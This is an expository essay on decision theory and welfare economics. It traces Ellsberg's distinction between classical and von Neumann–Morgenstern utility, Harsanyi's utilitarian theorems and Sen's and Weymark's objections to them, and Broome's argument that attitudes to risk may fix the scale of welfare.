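# Ellsberg's 1954 objection that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility does not measure welfare

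## Two quantities called utility, and Ellsberg's case for keeping them apart

Utility, in economics and decision theory, is a number that stands for how much a person values an outcome. The word has two technical meanings, which are easy to run together because the inventors of the second kept the name of the first. Economists of the late nineteenth century meant the satisfaction that an outcome gives. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), used the name for a set of numbers that an observer works out from a person's choices among gambles. In 1954 the American economist Daniel Ellsberg (1931–2023) published an article in the *Economic Journal*, "Classic and Current Notions of 'Measurable Utility'", that set the two apart. (Ellsberg is better known for leaking the Pentagon Papers in 1971 and, among decision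 theorists, for a 1961 paradox about unknown probabilities, which is a separate matter.)

The difference matters because, if the new numbers measured the old quantity, offering a person gambles would be enough to show how much one outcome matters to them compared with another. If the old quantity were also the person's welfare, meaning how well their life goes for them, gambles would measure welfare too. John Harsanyi's defence of utilitarianism relies on a step of this kind, and a related question comes up in arguments that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility.

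### Classical utility and the ordinalist attack

Classical utility, *v* from here on, is defined without reference to gambles. William Stanley Jevons in 1871 and Alfred Marshall in 1890 used it to explain what people buy. Each additional loaf of bread adds less to a person's satisfaction than the one before, and at some point the next loaf is not worth its price. *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory* (Fishburn, 1988) traces this idea of diminishing returns to the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1738. It also quotes a later description of utility in Jevons's and Marshall's period as "a psychological entity measurable in its own right".

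Economists argued about how measurable utility, in the sense of satisfaction, was. Lenfant's *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Utility Measurement* reviews a history of the subject by Ivan Moscati, who holds that the first generation thought of measurement as physicists did, as choosing a unit of satisfaction and counting how many units an outcome contains. On such a scale, zero means no satisfaction at all. The dispute over von Neumann and Morgenstern requires only a cardinal scale, which is weaker. Its zero and unit can be chosen freely, but the relative size of differences is meaningful. The usual comparison is temperature. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every reading by a positive number and adds a constant (a positive affine transformation), so a rise that is twice as large as another in Celsius is also twice as large in Fahrenheit.

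Irving Fisher, Vilfredo Pareto and Eugen Slutsky, writing between the 1890s and the 1910s, dropped even this. In the view later called ordinalism, utility represents only a ranking. If the numbers 0, 36 and 100 represent somebody's ranking of three outcomes, then 0, 99 and 100 or 1, 2 and 3 represent it equally well. The Mises Institute's *III. Utility Theory* gives two arguments for this view: satisfaction has no objective unit, so nobody can measure it, and a choice shows only that the chooser prefers one thing to another, not by how much.

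Some economists still tried to measure strength of preference. In the 1920s and 1930s, Ragnar Frisch, Oskar Lange and Franz Alt pointed out that people compare the strength of their preferences all the time, and worked out axioms for such comparisons. Fishburn illustrates the method with money. You name the sum for which your preference for 100 dollars over that sum is exactly as strong as your preference for that sum over nothing. If you name 40 dollars, then 40 lies halfway between 0 and 100 on your scale of *v*. Finding the midpoint between 0 and 40 in the same way, then the one between 40 and 100, and so on, gives you a cardinal scale without using gambles. An ordinalist would object that your answers are introspective reports, which no purchase could confirm.

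### The theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took another route to a cardinal scale. They started from preferences among lotteries, a lottery being a set of possible outcomes each with a known probability, and placed conditions on those preferences. Later writers tidied the conditions into four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers the first lottery to the second and the second to the third also prefers the first to the third.
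- Continuity: if the person prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C (a high enough chance of A, with C otherwise) is better than B, and some other mixture of A and C is worse than B. No outcome is infinitely good or infinitely bad.
- Independence: if the person prefers A to B, then the person also prefers a lottery that gives A with some probability and C otherwise to one that gives B with that same probability and C otherwise. The chance of C is common to both, so it should make no difference.

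Somebody who satisfies all four behaves as though attaching a number *u* to each outcome and always preferring the lottery with the higher expected utility. For a lottery that yields outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, that is the average

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by such an average satisfies the four axioms. The function *u* is unique up to a positive affine transformation, so if *u* represents a person's preferences, then so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, and no other function does.

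The proof shows where the numbers come from. For any outcome x between the best and the worst, there is exactly one probability at which the person is indifferent between having x for certain and having a lottery that gives the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. Let *u*(x) be that probability, so that the best outcome scores 1 and the worst 0. By independence, the person is indifferent when each outcome in a lottery is replaced with its equivalent best-or-worst lottery. Only the best and worst outcomes then remain, and the total chance of the best one is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ). The person wants the best outcome to be as likely as possible, and so ranks lotteries by that sum. On this 0-to-1 scale, the vNM utility of an outcome is therefore the probability at which the person would just accept the gamble in place of that outcome.

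Moscati, in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, adds that the person must understand the probabilities, must not distort them, and must get nothing out of gambling itself, only out of the prizes. None of this refers to satisfaction or strength of preference.

Readers had reasons to take the theorem for a return of the classical quantity. It delivered a scale called utility that was unique up to positive affine transformations, as Frisch, Lange and Alt had already derived from strength of preference. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also presented it as a way around the ordinalists' objections. As Lenfant quotes them, the failure of one device (Pareto's comparison of differences in utility) "need not exclude the possibility of achieving the same end by another device", and the new device narrowed the permissible transformations of the scale "to precisely the same extent". This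 is true, but it concerns only how freely the numbers can be chosen, and two different quantities, such as length and temperature in Celsius, can both be cardinal. The presentation also made the theorem easier to misread. According to Fishburn, von Neumann and Morgenstern stated their axioms in a terse and enigmatic style and published their proof only with the second edition of 1947, and other writers took about a decade to clear up the misunderstandings.

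### One person, two scales

An invented example, not Ellsberg's, shows how much the two scales can differ. A person's job search can end in no job, a tolerable job or an ideal one, and the person's classical utilities for these outcomes are 0, 36 and 100. But the person is cautious about risk, and chooses among lotteries as if the utility of each outcome were the square root of its classical utility (*u* = √*v*), which gives 0, 6 and 10.

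Suppose the person can have the tolerable job for certain or hold out for the ideal one and risk ending up with nothing. With a 60% chance of the ideal job, holding out has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, the same as the tolerable job for certain, so the person is indifferent. With both scales stretched or shrunk to run from 0 to 1, they look like this:

| | Classical utility, *v* | vNM utility, *u* |
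|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | 0 | 0 |
| Middle outcome | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| Best outcome | 1 | 1 |
| Step from worst to middle | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| Step from middle to best | 0.64 | 0.4 |

Both scales put the outcomes in the same order, but the step from no job to a tolerable one is the larger of the two on the vNM scale and the smaller on the classical scale. So which change appears to do more for this person's satisfaction depends on the scale used. Rescaling can't remove this difference, because no positive affine transformation changes which of two steps is larger.

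The person in the example satisfies all four axioms, as does anyone who maximises the expectation of some *u*, and √*v* can serve as *u*. But the person doesn't maximise expected *classical* utility. Somebody who did would hold out for the ideal job at any chance above 36%, because 0.36 × 100 is 36. At every probability between 36% and 60%, the person turns down a gamble with higher expected satisfaction than the tolerable job. At 50%, for example, holding out gives 50 units of satisfaction on average, against 36 for the sure thing. One may think this choice overcautious, but the axioms allow it.

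An observer who sees only someone's choices among gambles cannot work out *v*. Imagine a second job-seeker whose classical utilities are 0, 60 and 100 and who, unlike the first, simply maximises expected classical utility. This person is also indifferent at a 60% chance, and makes the same choices as the first among all lotteries over these three outcomes. The first finds a tolerable job rather disappointing but is cautious, while the second finds it quite good and isn't cautious at all.

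Moscati, in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, describes a 1728 letter in which the mathematician Gabriel Cramer suggested the square root as a formula for the value of money to a sensible person, reasoning that a hundred million gives more satisfaction than ten million but not ten times as much. Cramer's square root converts money into satisfaction, while the one in the example converts satisfaction into vNM utility. When the prizes are sums of money, both kinds of curvature can be present, and an experimenter who plots *u* against money sees only their combined effect.

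### What Ellsberg argued

In 1952 Ellsberg finished his undergraduate thesis at Harvard on von Neumann and Morgenstern's contributions to the theory of decisions. He developed part of it into the *Economic Journal* article during a year at King's College, Cambridge, in 1952–53.

The article separates the two indices by what economists used them for and how they obtained them. Jevons and Marshall applied their index to riskless choices, while von Neumann and Morgenstern applied theirs to risky ones. Ellsberg's rule for telling quantities apart was that a thing is "what is measured by a particular operation", a phrase that Lenfant takes from Moscati's history. Asking how strongly somebody prefers an ideal job to a tolerable one is a different operation from finding the odds at which the person would gamble one against the other. By Ellsberg's rule, the two indices therefore measure different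 quantities, even if textbooks call both "utility".

Fishburn later pointed out that both indices must rank certain outcomes in the same order, since a certain outcome is a lottery with one prize. But *u* need not be a positive affine transformation of *v*, so their averages can rank lotteries quite differently. He illustrates the difference in *Expected Utility* (Fishburn, 1988) with an equation in which the utility of 300 dollars equals half the utility of nothing plus half the utility of 800 dollars. For von Neumann and Morgenstern, this means that the person is indifferent between 300 dollars for certain and an even chance of 800 dollars or nothing. For Bernoulli, it means that, chance aside, the person's preference for 300 dollars over nothing is as strong as the preference for 800 over 300. Either statement could be true of someone while the other is false.

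Ellsberg's rule about operations is stronger than the argument needs. Taken strictly, it would imply that mercury and electrical thermometers measure two different temperatures, since they involve different operations. Nobody concludes that, because the readings agree wherever anyone has checked. Gambles and satisfaction might likewise give two measures of one quantity, but anyone who wants to infer satisfaction from choices between gambles has to show that the two sets of readings agree. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can't show this, because it involves only one set.

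He also doubted that the new theory predicted behaviour as well as its supporters thought. He wrote that rules using the mean, the variance (how widely the payoffs spread around their average) or other features of the distribution of money payoffs "might produce fully as good predictions" as expected utility. This was hard to settle from a few observations, because the two kinds of rule can agree on some gambles and differ on others. For example, one rule might value a gamble at its mean less half its standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. An even chance of 0 or 100 dollars is then worth 25 dollars, the same value it has for a person who maximises the expected square root of money. But an even chance of 36 or 100 dollars is worth 52 dollars by the first rule and 64 dollars by the second.

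This also matters for measuring satisfaction. If expected utility had predicted choices far better than any rival, someone might have argued that *u* must correspond to something real in the chooser's mind. That argument is much weaker if a rule without utilities predicts choices equally well. Ellsberg also had reservations about whether a reasonable person ought to be consistent in the ways the axioms require. The distinction between the indices does not depend on these reservations, since it holds even for someone who satisfies the axioms perfectly and thinks everyone should.

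### What his contemporaries thought the numbers measured

In *Between Worlds*, Moscati and Zappia (2024) credit Ellsberg, at 23, with being the first to clarify the peculiar sense in which von Neumann and Morgenstern used a utility function. This is a little generous. In *Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility* (1950), Jacob Marschak had already defined utility as the quantity whose expectation a rational person maximises, and called it measurable "in this sense", which leaves out satisfaction. Fishburn's list of writers who clarified the matter includes Marschak, Robert Strotz, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, and William Baumol, but not Ellsberg. Ellsberg contributed an article devoted to comparing this utility directly with the older notion.

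Baumol began as an opponent of the theory. HET Website's *Expected Utility Hypothesis* lists his 1951 article on the utility index with the subtitle "an ordinalist view". By 1958 he had found a description of the index that ordinalists could accept, "the cardinal utility which is ordinal". The scale is mathematically cardinal, but it is derived entirely from judgements that one lottery is better than another. Luce and Raiffa's textbook *Games and Decisions* appeared in 1957, and Fishburn counts it among the works that rid readers of the old associations of the word "utility".

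In 1948 the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage, early supporters of the theory, argued that because people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, the curve for the utility of money must flatten at first and then steepen. *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017) recounts that Paul Samuelson, then a severe critic of the theory, was scornful and thought there was as much to learn about gambling from Dostoyevsky as from Pascal. Friedman and Savage's argument illustrates how hard it was in practice to keep choice and satisfaction apart. Their curve is harmless as a summary of choices, but if it measured satisfaction, it would mean that over some range each extra dollar pleases people more than the one before, and lottery ticket sales seem weak evidence for that.

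Friedman and Savage also proposed a test, which Moscati illustrates with numbers. Suppose a person is indifferent between 600 dollars for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of 1,000 dollars and a 40% chance of 500. If the utility of 500 is set at 0 and that of 1,000 at 1, the utility of 600 is 0.6. Suppose the person is also indifferent between 1,000 dollars for certain and a 20% chance of 10,000 with 500 otherwise. Then the utility of 10,000 is 5, and the theory predicts indifference between 600 dollars and a 12% chance of 10,000 with 500 otherwise, since 0.12 × 5 is 0.6. Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee took up the idea of testing the theory, using small sums of real money with ten Harvard students and five National Guardsmen, and concluded in 1951 that the results supported it. But passing such a test shows only that a person's choices among gambles are consistent with one another.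 Subjects never have to say how much better 1,000 dollars would be than 600, so the job-seeker with *u* = √*v* would always pass.

By 1952 Friedman and Savage had come to see utility numbers as a convention that helps predict choices, and to hold that whether the numbers measure anything further is not a question about the theory. Lenfant, following Moscati, groups their view with those of Strotz, Armen Alchian and Ellsberg. Strotz held that measurement "is always invented and never discovered". *Expected utility* (2002) quotes Savage's warning, in a book published the same year as Ellsberg's article, against confusing the new utility function with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations". It also reports that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves denied that the cardinal character of their scale had any normative significance.

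The separation had wide support by 1954, though people supported it for different reasons. If someone thinks classical utility is obsolete, keeping the two apart only clarifies terminology, because they accept just one of the quantities anyway. But the separation is a loss for anyone who still thinks it makes sense to ask how much better one outcome is than another, because the only scale that anyone could build from choices is the wrong one for answering that question, or at least not obviously the right one.

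A few economists resisted. Vickrey (1945), in *Measuring marginal utility*, proposed studying people's reactions to risk because economists had been unable to infer from budgets and market prices what an extra dollar is worth to people, and hoped the results would bear on the distribution of income. The results could do so only if the utility scale derived from gambles also measured the value of income when no gamble is involved. Vickrey's stated principle, however, was that rational people maximise the expectation of *some* function, which leaves open what the function measures.

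Harsanyi (1953), in *Cardinal utility in welfare economics and in the theory of risk-taking*, came closest to saying that the two scales coincide. He held that cardinal utility rests on the same principle in both fields, and attributed the differences between them to circumstances such as the irrationality of gamblers and people's unequal chances in society. Irrationality may well explain how people behave in casinos, but it doesn't fit the job-seeker in the example, who satisfies every axiom. To call that person irrational, Harsanyi would have needed a further principle that a reasonable person takes risks in proportion to satisfaction. Two years later he built a theory of social welfare on vNM utilities.

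## Harsanyi's theorems and the objection of Sen and Weymark

Utilitarians hold that one state of affairs is better than another if it contains more total welfare, but for a long time they took the adding for granted. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that Jeremy Bentham told readers to sum the good and bad that an act does to each person, and that John Stuart Mill called the general happiness a good to all persons taken together, without explicitly calling it a sum. Neither explained why a plain sum is right rather than, say, a formula that gives extra weight to people who are badly off. Harsanyi offered two theorems to fill this gap, which Samuelson later called "the resurrection for ethics of additive hedonism".

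### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered a fixed group of people and an observer who ranks outcomes for the group as a whole. The theorem has three premises:

- Each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The observer's preferences among lotteries satisfy them too.
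- If everyone in the group is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer.

It follows that the observer's utility W is, apart from an added constant, a weighted sum of the individual vNM utilities:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ.

The third premise is a Pareto condition: the observer agrees with the group whenever all its members agree. This weak form does not require the weights to be positive. Harsanyi later used a stronger form, in which the observer prefers A to B if at least one person does and nobody prefers B to A. Every weight must then be positive.

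Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use two people, Ann and Bob, to explain why the observer has to add. Put each person's vNM utility on a scale from 0 (worst outcome) to 1 (best). Write W(a, b) for the observer's utility when Ann is at a and Bob is at b, and let W(0, 0) be 0. Now compare two ways of tossing a fair coin:

- Together: heads puts Ann at a and Bob at b, and tails puts both at 0.
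- Apart: heads puts Ann at a and Bob at 0, and tails puts Ann at 0 and Bob at b.

Ann has an even chance of a or 0 either way, and Bob has an even chance of b or 0. Both are indifferent, so the observer must be too. Since the observer values a lottery at its average utility,

½W(a, b) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b),

and therefore W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b). Ann's fortunes and Bob's make separate contributions to the total.

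Ann's contribution must also be proportional to a. The vNM scale is built so that Ann is indifferent between being at a for certain and a lottery that gives her the best outcome with probability a and the worst otherwise. If Bob stays at 0 throughout, he is indifferent too, so the observer is indifferent and W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Bob, so W(a, b) is a weighted sum of a and b, with weights W(1, 0) and W(0, 1).

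This proof assumes that anything that can happen to Ann can be combined with anything that can happen to Bob. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi made the assumption explicit only in 1992. The theorem holds without it, but then the weights may not be unique.

Someone who values equality for its own sake seems to have a reason to prefer the first coin toss, even though neither Ann nor Bob prefers it. If a and b stand for equal welfare, Ann and Bob end up equal however the coin lands in the first toss, and unequal however it lands in the second. Greaves lists this among the objections to Harsanyi's premises. Sen and Weymark grant the premises, so their objection is different.

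### The impartial observer theorem

Harsanyi had already published another argument in 1953. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, he explains it with a millionaire who has a personal preference for capitalism because socialism would make him a badly paid official. To make a moral judgement, the millionaire has to choose between the two systems as though he had an equal chance of ending up in anybody's position, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. If he satisfies the vNM axioms, he will value each system at the average utility of its members, (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n, and with a fixed population the highest average is also the highest sum. Vickrey had suggested a similar idea in 1945. John Rawls later used a similar thought experiment to conclude instead that society should favour its worst-off members, which Harsanyi blamed on a faulty decision rule.

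### Why Harsanyi took this for utilitarianism

Neither theorem assumes that utilities should be added. The aggregation theorem requires only that the individuals and the observer be consistent, and that the observer not go against the group when its members agree. Harsanyi called this last requirement, the Pareto condition, "a very weak and hardly objectionable moral postulate". Anyone who wants social welfare to be something other than a sum of these utilities, for example a sum with a deduction for inequality, has to give up one of the premises.

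Harsanyi also had a reason to treat the utilities as people's interests. If what is good for people is what they prefer, then a person's vNM utility function contains everything the impartial observer could want to know, including how much risk the person would run to get one thing instead of another. A scale derived from gambles seems well suited to the observer's problem, because deciding whether a gain to the rich is worth a loss to the poor becomes deciding whether to accept some chance of being poor for some chance of being rich.

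So if *u* measures welfare, something very close to utilitarianism follows from premises that many people accept without having thought about utilitarianism.

### A sum of what?

The economist Amartya Sen objected in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976). He also had doubts about the axioms, but for the sake of argument he supposed that individuals and society both satisfy them. Social welfare is then a weighted sum of the von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers, which he called V-values. But people who deny that social welfare is a simple sum of individual welfares may be talking about other numbers, and Sen saw "no obligation to talk about V-values only".

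Two people like the cautious job-seeker in the earlier example illustrate the problem. Both have *u* = √*v*, where *v* stands for welfare, and both count equally. Option X gives both people the tolerable job. Option Y gives the ideal job to one and no job to the other.

| | Welfare of the two people | Sum of classical utilities | Sum of vNM utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 36 and 36 | 72 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
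| Option Y | 100 and 0 | 100 | 10 + 0 = 10 |

An observer who maximises the sum of vNM utilities chooses X and satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises, while a utilitarian who adds up welfare chooses Y. They differ because vNM utility here is the square root of welfare, so a given gain in welfare adds less to a person's vNM utility the better off that person already is. Moving from X to Y raises one person's welfare by 64 and lowers the other's by 36, but it raises the first person's vNM utility by only 4 and lowers the second's by 6. Philosophers call the observer's rule prioritarian because it adds up benefits but gives a benefit more weight the worse off the recipient is. The theorem therefore allows the sum of vNM utilities to be a sum of *transformed* welfare that favours the worse off.

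Sen's numbers have the same structure. An observer judges that two people have welfare of 5 and 2 in one state of society and 10 and 0 in another, and recommends the first even though its total is 7 rather than 10. The observer can still satisfy the vNM axioms. The V-values are 7 and 4 in the first state and 10 and 0 in the second, which total 11 and 10. Adding the V-values favors the recommended state because they already include the observer's views on distribution.

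*A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (Weymark 1991) gave the objection a more formal basis. If we square the job-seeker's expected utility for each lottery, the squares represent the same preferences equally well, because none of the numbers is negative and squaring therefore preserves their order. The three certain outcomes then score 0, 36 and 100, which are their classical utilities. A 60% chance of the ideal job, with no job otherwise, has an expected utility of 6, so it scores 36. The tolerable job also scores 36, as it should, because the job-seeker is indifferent between the two.

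With the squares, a lottery's score is no longer the average of its outcomes' scores. (For the 60% chance, that average would be 60.) Only *u* and its positive affine transformations have this averaging property, which makes them convenient. But the axioms are about which lotteries a person prefers, and they don't require welfare to average in this way. If the observer uses the squared numbers, adding their square roots gives the same social ranking, but the rule is no longer linear. Weymark concluded that whether social welfare is linear in individual utilities has no significance, since it depends on an "arbitrary" choice of representation.

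The objection that the theory gives only a ranking can be made even though its scale is supposed to be cardinal, because the scale is derived only from a ranking of lotteries, as Baumol had recognised. Weymark (2005) describes the objection in these terms in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, though he grants that it ignored a feature of expected utility theory that Broome and Risse had pointed out.

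### The exchange of 1975–77

Harsanyi had attacked Sen in 1975, before Sen's article appeared, arguing that people who want to subtract something for inequality make a mathematical mistake. A cautious person may reasonably value a gamble for money at less than its average payoff, and by a larger margin the more the payoffs vary. But vNM utilities already reflect this caution, so subtracting for the spread of a gamble's utilities would count it twice. Harsanyi thought that egalitarians made the same mistake when they subtracted for the spread of utilities across people, and called it an "illegitimate transfer of a mathematical relationship" from money to utility.

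Harsanyi was right about vNM utilities, and Sen agreed, writing that it would be "grotesque" to define a non-linear social welfare function on them. But Sen meant the function to apply to *welfare*. If welfare is *v*, it doesn't already include the job-seekers' caution, so taking square roots doesn't count that caution twice. Harsanyi's argument works against Sen only if *u* and *v* are the same, which was the point in dispute.

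In his 1977 rejoinder, Harsanyi argued instead that if Sen accepts the axioms, he too has to choose whatever maximises a weighted sum of vNM utilities. Sen would then act as a utilitarian does and only refuse to call the numbers welfare, which Harsanyi described as a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen replied in the same volume, in *Non-Linear Social Welfare Functions* (1977), that the theorem yields "only linearity", not utilitarianism as such.

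Harsanyi had a point, since he and Sen would both choose X for two cautious job-seekers with equal weights, provided that both accept the axioms. But a classical utilitarian like Bentham would choose Y. If *v* exists, the name for the numbers matters, because with cautious people Harsanyi's theorem supports a policy that the original utilitarians would have rejected. The charge of camouflage is fair only if *v* does not exist, and Harsanyi gave no argument for that in the rejoinder.

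Greaves suggests that Harsanyi may have been relying on operationalism, the principle that a quantity is meaningful only if some procedure measures it. Ellsberg had used a similar principle to distinguish the two utilities, because each had its own procedure. An operationalist who doesn't count introspection as a procedure can recognize only *u* as meaningful. Sen was willing to count introspection, and he pointed out that the impartial observer's utilities also depend on it, since nobody ever observes a choice between a chance of being Ann and a chance of being Bob. His point seems right about the impartial observer theorem, but it is less damaging to the aggregation theorem, where the individual utilities come from people's preferences about their own lives.

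Sen objected that one can't settle a moral issue by defining utilities so that "the only operation they are good for is addition". He wanted an argument that starts from welfare as utilitarians understood it before vNM utility was introduced. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) try to provide one in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. They begin with a classical utilitarian who ranks certain outcomes by total *v*, and assume that this utilitarian can extend the ranking to lotteries while satisfying the vNM axioms and the Pareto condition. If the range of possible outcomes is rich enough, then each person's *v* is a positive affine transformation of that person's *u*, and any other observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must maximise a weighted sum of *v*.

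The cautious job-seekers show how much depends on the assumption that the ranking can be extended. Suppose that the utilitarian can either give both of them the tolerable job or toss a coin that gives both the ideal job on heads and no job on tails. The toss has an expected total of 100 units of welfare, against 72 for the tolerable jobs, so a utilitarian who maximises expected total welfare chooses it. Both job-seekers prefer the tolerable job, which gives each of them a vNM utility of 6, against an expected 5 from the toss. The utilitarian's choice therefore violates the Pareto condition. Valuing lotteries in some other way wouldn't help, because the theorem would still require a weighted sum of square roots, and with equal weights that sum ranks X above Y.

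Fleurbaey and Mongin's result therefore implies that unless *u* and *v* agree for everybody, a classical utilitarian must either give up the vNM axioms for society or sometimes go against what everyone wants. Harsanyi could fairly have used this argument against Bentham. But it doesn't prove that *u* measures welfare, because a classical utilitarian may think that people are too cautious for their own good and be prepared to overrule them.

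### The weights between persons

The example assumes that both job-seekers count equally. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem doesn't fix the weights on people's utilities, and this problem would remain even if *u* measured each person's welfare perfectly, because the unit of a vNM scale is arbitrary. The scale would then show whether one change matters twice as much to Ann as another, but not whether a change matters more to Ann than to Bob.

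The choice of weights can reverse the ranking of X and Y. If the person who gets the ideal job under Y has a weight of 2 and the other a weight of 1, the weighted vNM total is 18 for X and 20 for Y. Rewriting the result as an unweighted sum is always possible but doesn't solve the problem, since doubling a person's scale has the same effect as doubling their weight. Greaves and Weymark therefore hold that Harsanyi could have established at most *weighted* utilitarianism.

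Harsanyi's remedy was to add an axiom of symmetry, which requires the observer to treat all individual utilities alike. But before the observer can treat a unit of Ann's utility like a unit of Bob's, somebody has to decide how large each unit is. Harsanyi thought people could do this by imagining themselves in each other's place. The impartial observer theorem relies on the same ability. Its equal weights come from the observer's equal chance of being each person, but the observer must already be able to compare being Ann in one job with being Bob in another.

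Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a weaker principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. This requires comparing who is better off, but not by how much. Together with Harsanyi's premises, it implies that everyone's weighted utility depends on their welfare in the same way. The two cautious job-seekers meet this condition if their weights are equal. But suppose that one has *u* = √*v* and the other *u* = *v*. For a rise in welfare from 0 to 36 to count equally whoever gets it, the cautious person's weight must be 6 times the other's, since 6 × 6 = 36. For a rise from 36 to 100, it must be 16 times the other's, since 16 × 4 = 64, so no weights satisfy both conditions. How to set the weights is a separate question from whether *u* measures welfare, but one can't always answer it while ignoring how people's attitudes to risk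 differ.

Other recent work fixes the weights without comparing welfare. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, start from Harsanyi's theorem and add axioms. One is anonymity, which means that it makes no difference who holds which preferences. Others limit how far the ranking may depend on which options are available and on what people think of the unavailable ones. The result is relative utilitarianism, which sets each person's utility at 0 for their worst alternative and 1 for their best, then adds the utilities. Depending on the set of axioms, the best and worst come either from the available options or from everything possible in the setting.

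The difference matters in an example they borrow from David Pearce. A planner chooses for five kindergarten children. Under one option, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the scales cover all possible alternatives, and these include the death of each of the other children, 1,000 toys score almost 1 for a child, and the cure wins by nearly 5 to 4. If the scales cover only the two available options, each of the four children scores a full point lower with one toy fewer, and the cure loses by 4 to 1. For the two cautious job-seekers, X scores 1.2 and Y scores 1 when the scales cover all three possible outcomes, and the two options tie when the scales cover only X and Y. Neither version gives Y the higher score, although Y has more total welfare, because rescaling *u* can't turn it into *v*.

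*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) traces the disagreement about weights to the choice of a common unit. To compare people, the planner picks some change to count as the same size for everyone and measures each person's utility in that unit. If the change raises Ann's vNM utility by 2 and Bob's by 5, their weights are 1/2 and 1/5. Relative utilitarianism in effect uses the step from a person's worst outcome to their best as the unit. Many units are valid, so settling the weights requires an ethical judgement about what counts as an equal benefit.

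Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, avoid the choice by giving up Harsanyi's form of the Pareto condition. They apply a version of it to how often society chooses each option, so that if everyone agrees that A should be chosen more often than B, society must choose A more often. This lets an economist judge a price change by how much money could be taken from each consumer afterward without leaving them worse off than before. The change passes if the median amount is at least zero. Nobody has to compare the strength of different people's preferences, but a change could pass because most consumers gained a dollar each, however much the rest lost.

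## Whether attitudes to risk can fix the scale of welfare after all

Sen's objection assumes that a person's welfare has its own scale, which vNM utility may not match. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the British philosopher John Broome calls this "the standard objection" to Harsanyi's case for utilitarianism. Broome doubts that we have such a scale to begin with, and thinks gambles may help supply one.

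### Bernoulli's hypothesis

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome gives the name Bernoulli's hypothesis to the claim that one lottery is better for a person than another exactly when it has the higher expected welfare. The hypothesis is compatible with caution about money, which may come only from diminishing returns. What the hypothesis rules out is caution about welfare itself. An even chance of welfare 100 or 0 has to be exactly as good for a person as welfare 50 for certain. (If uncertainty makes the person anxious, the anxiety is part of the outcomes and lowers their welfare.)

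The hypothesis concerns what is better for a person, which may not be what the person prefers. So Broome could say of the job-seeker with *u* = √*v* either that *v* isn't really welfare or that the job-seeker is too cautious for their own good. Greaves also reads Harsanyi's premises as claims about what is better for people. Even on this reading, a ranking of what is better for someone could satisfy the vNM axioms and still be risk-averse about welfare, so Broome needs a further reason to think that it isn't.

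Broome's reason starts from a doubt about amounts of good. Utilitarians need to know how much better one thing is than another, but in a passage that Greaves quotes, Broome doubts that we have "a clear intuitive concept of good that is quantitative in this sense". We do, however, weigh possible gains against possible losses. Suppose an operation is equally likely to improve or worsen a patient's sight. To decide whether the operation is good for the patient, somebody has to judge whether the improvement would be a bigger change than the deterioration. Broome suggests that such judgements may be part of what gives amounts of good their meaning. Calling the gain bigger would then mean, at least in part, that it is worth an equal risk of the loss. If that is all it means, nobody can be cautious about welfare, because turning down the gamble on the patient's behalf is the same thing as counting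 the loss as the bigger change.

However, people also weigh gains against losses when no gamble is involved. They give up a good year now for better ones later, or help one child even though another will be worse off. If those judgements imply a different scale, Broome has to explain why the scale derived from gambles should take precedence.

A dislike of risk also seems to be different from diminishing returns, even when both lead to the same choice. Stefánsson and Bradley (2019), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, retell Bengt Hansson's story of a professional gambler who owns one copy of a favourite book and turns down an even chance of three copies or none. A decision analyst infers that the gambler is averse to risk. The gambler says this is nonsense, since a second and third copy would be worth almost nothing to him. Somebody else might value all three copies equally and refuse the same gamble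 because they dislike risk. If having no copies is assigned a utility of 0, one copy has more than half the vNM utility of three for both people.

Decision theorists often reply that nobody can say how much they value outcomes without consulting their preferences about gambles. Stefánsson and Bradley answer that the gambler can know why he refused without knowing exactly how much the books are worth to him. This seems right, and it counts against the strongest version of Broome's suggestion, on which the two refusals would not differ at all. It is less of a problem if gambles only make more precise a rough notion of amount that people already have.

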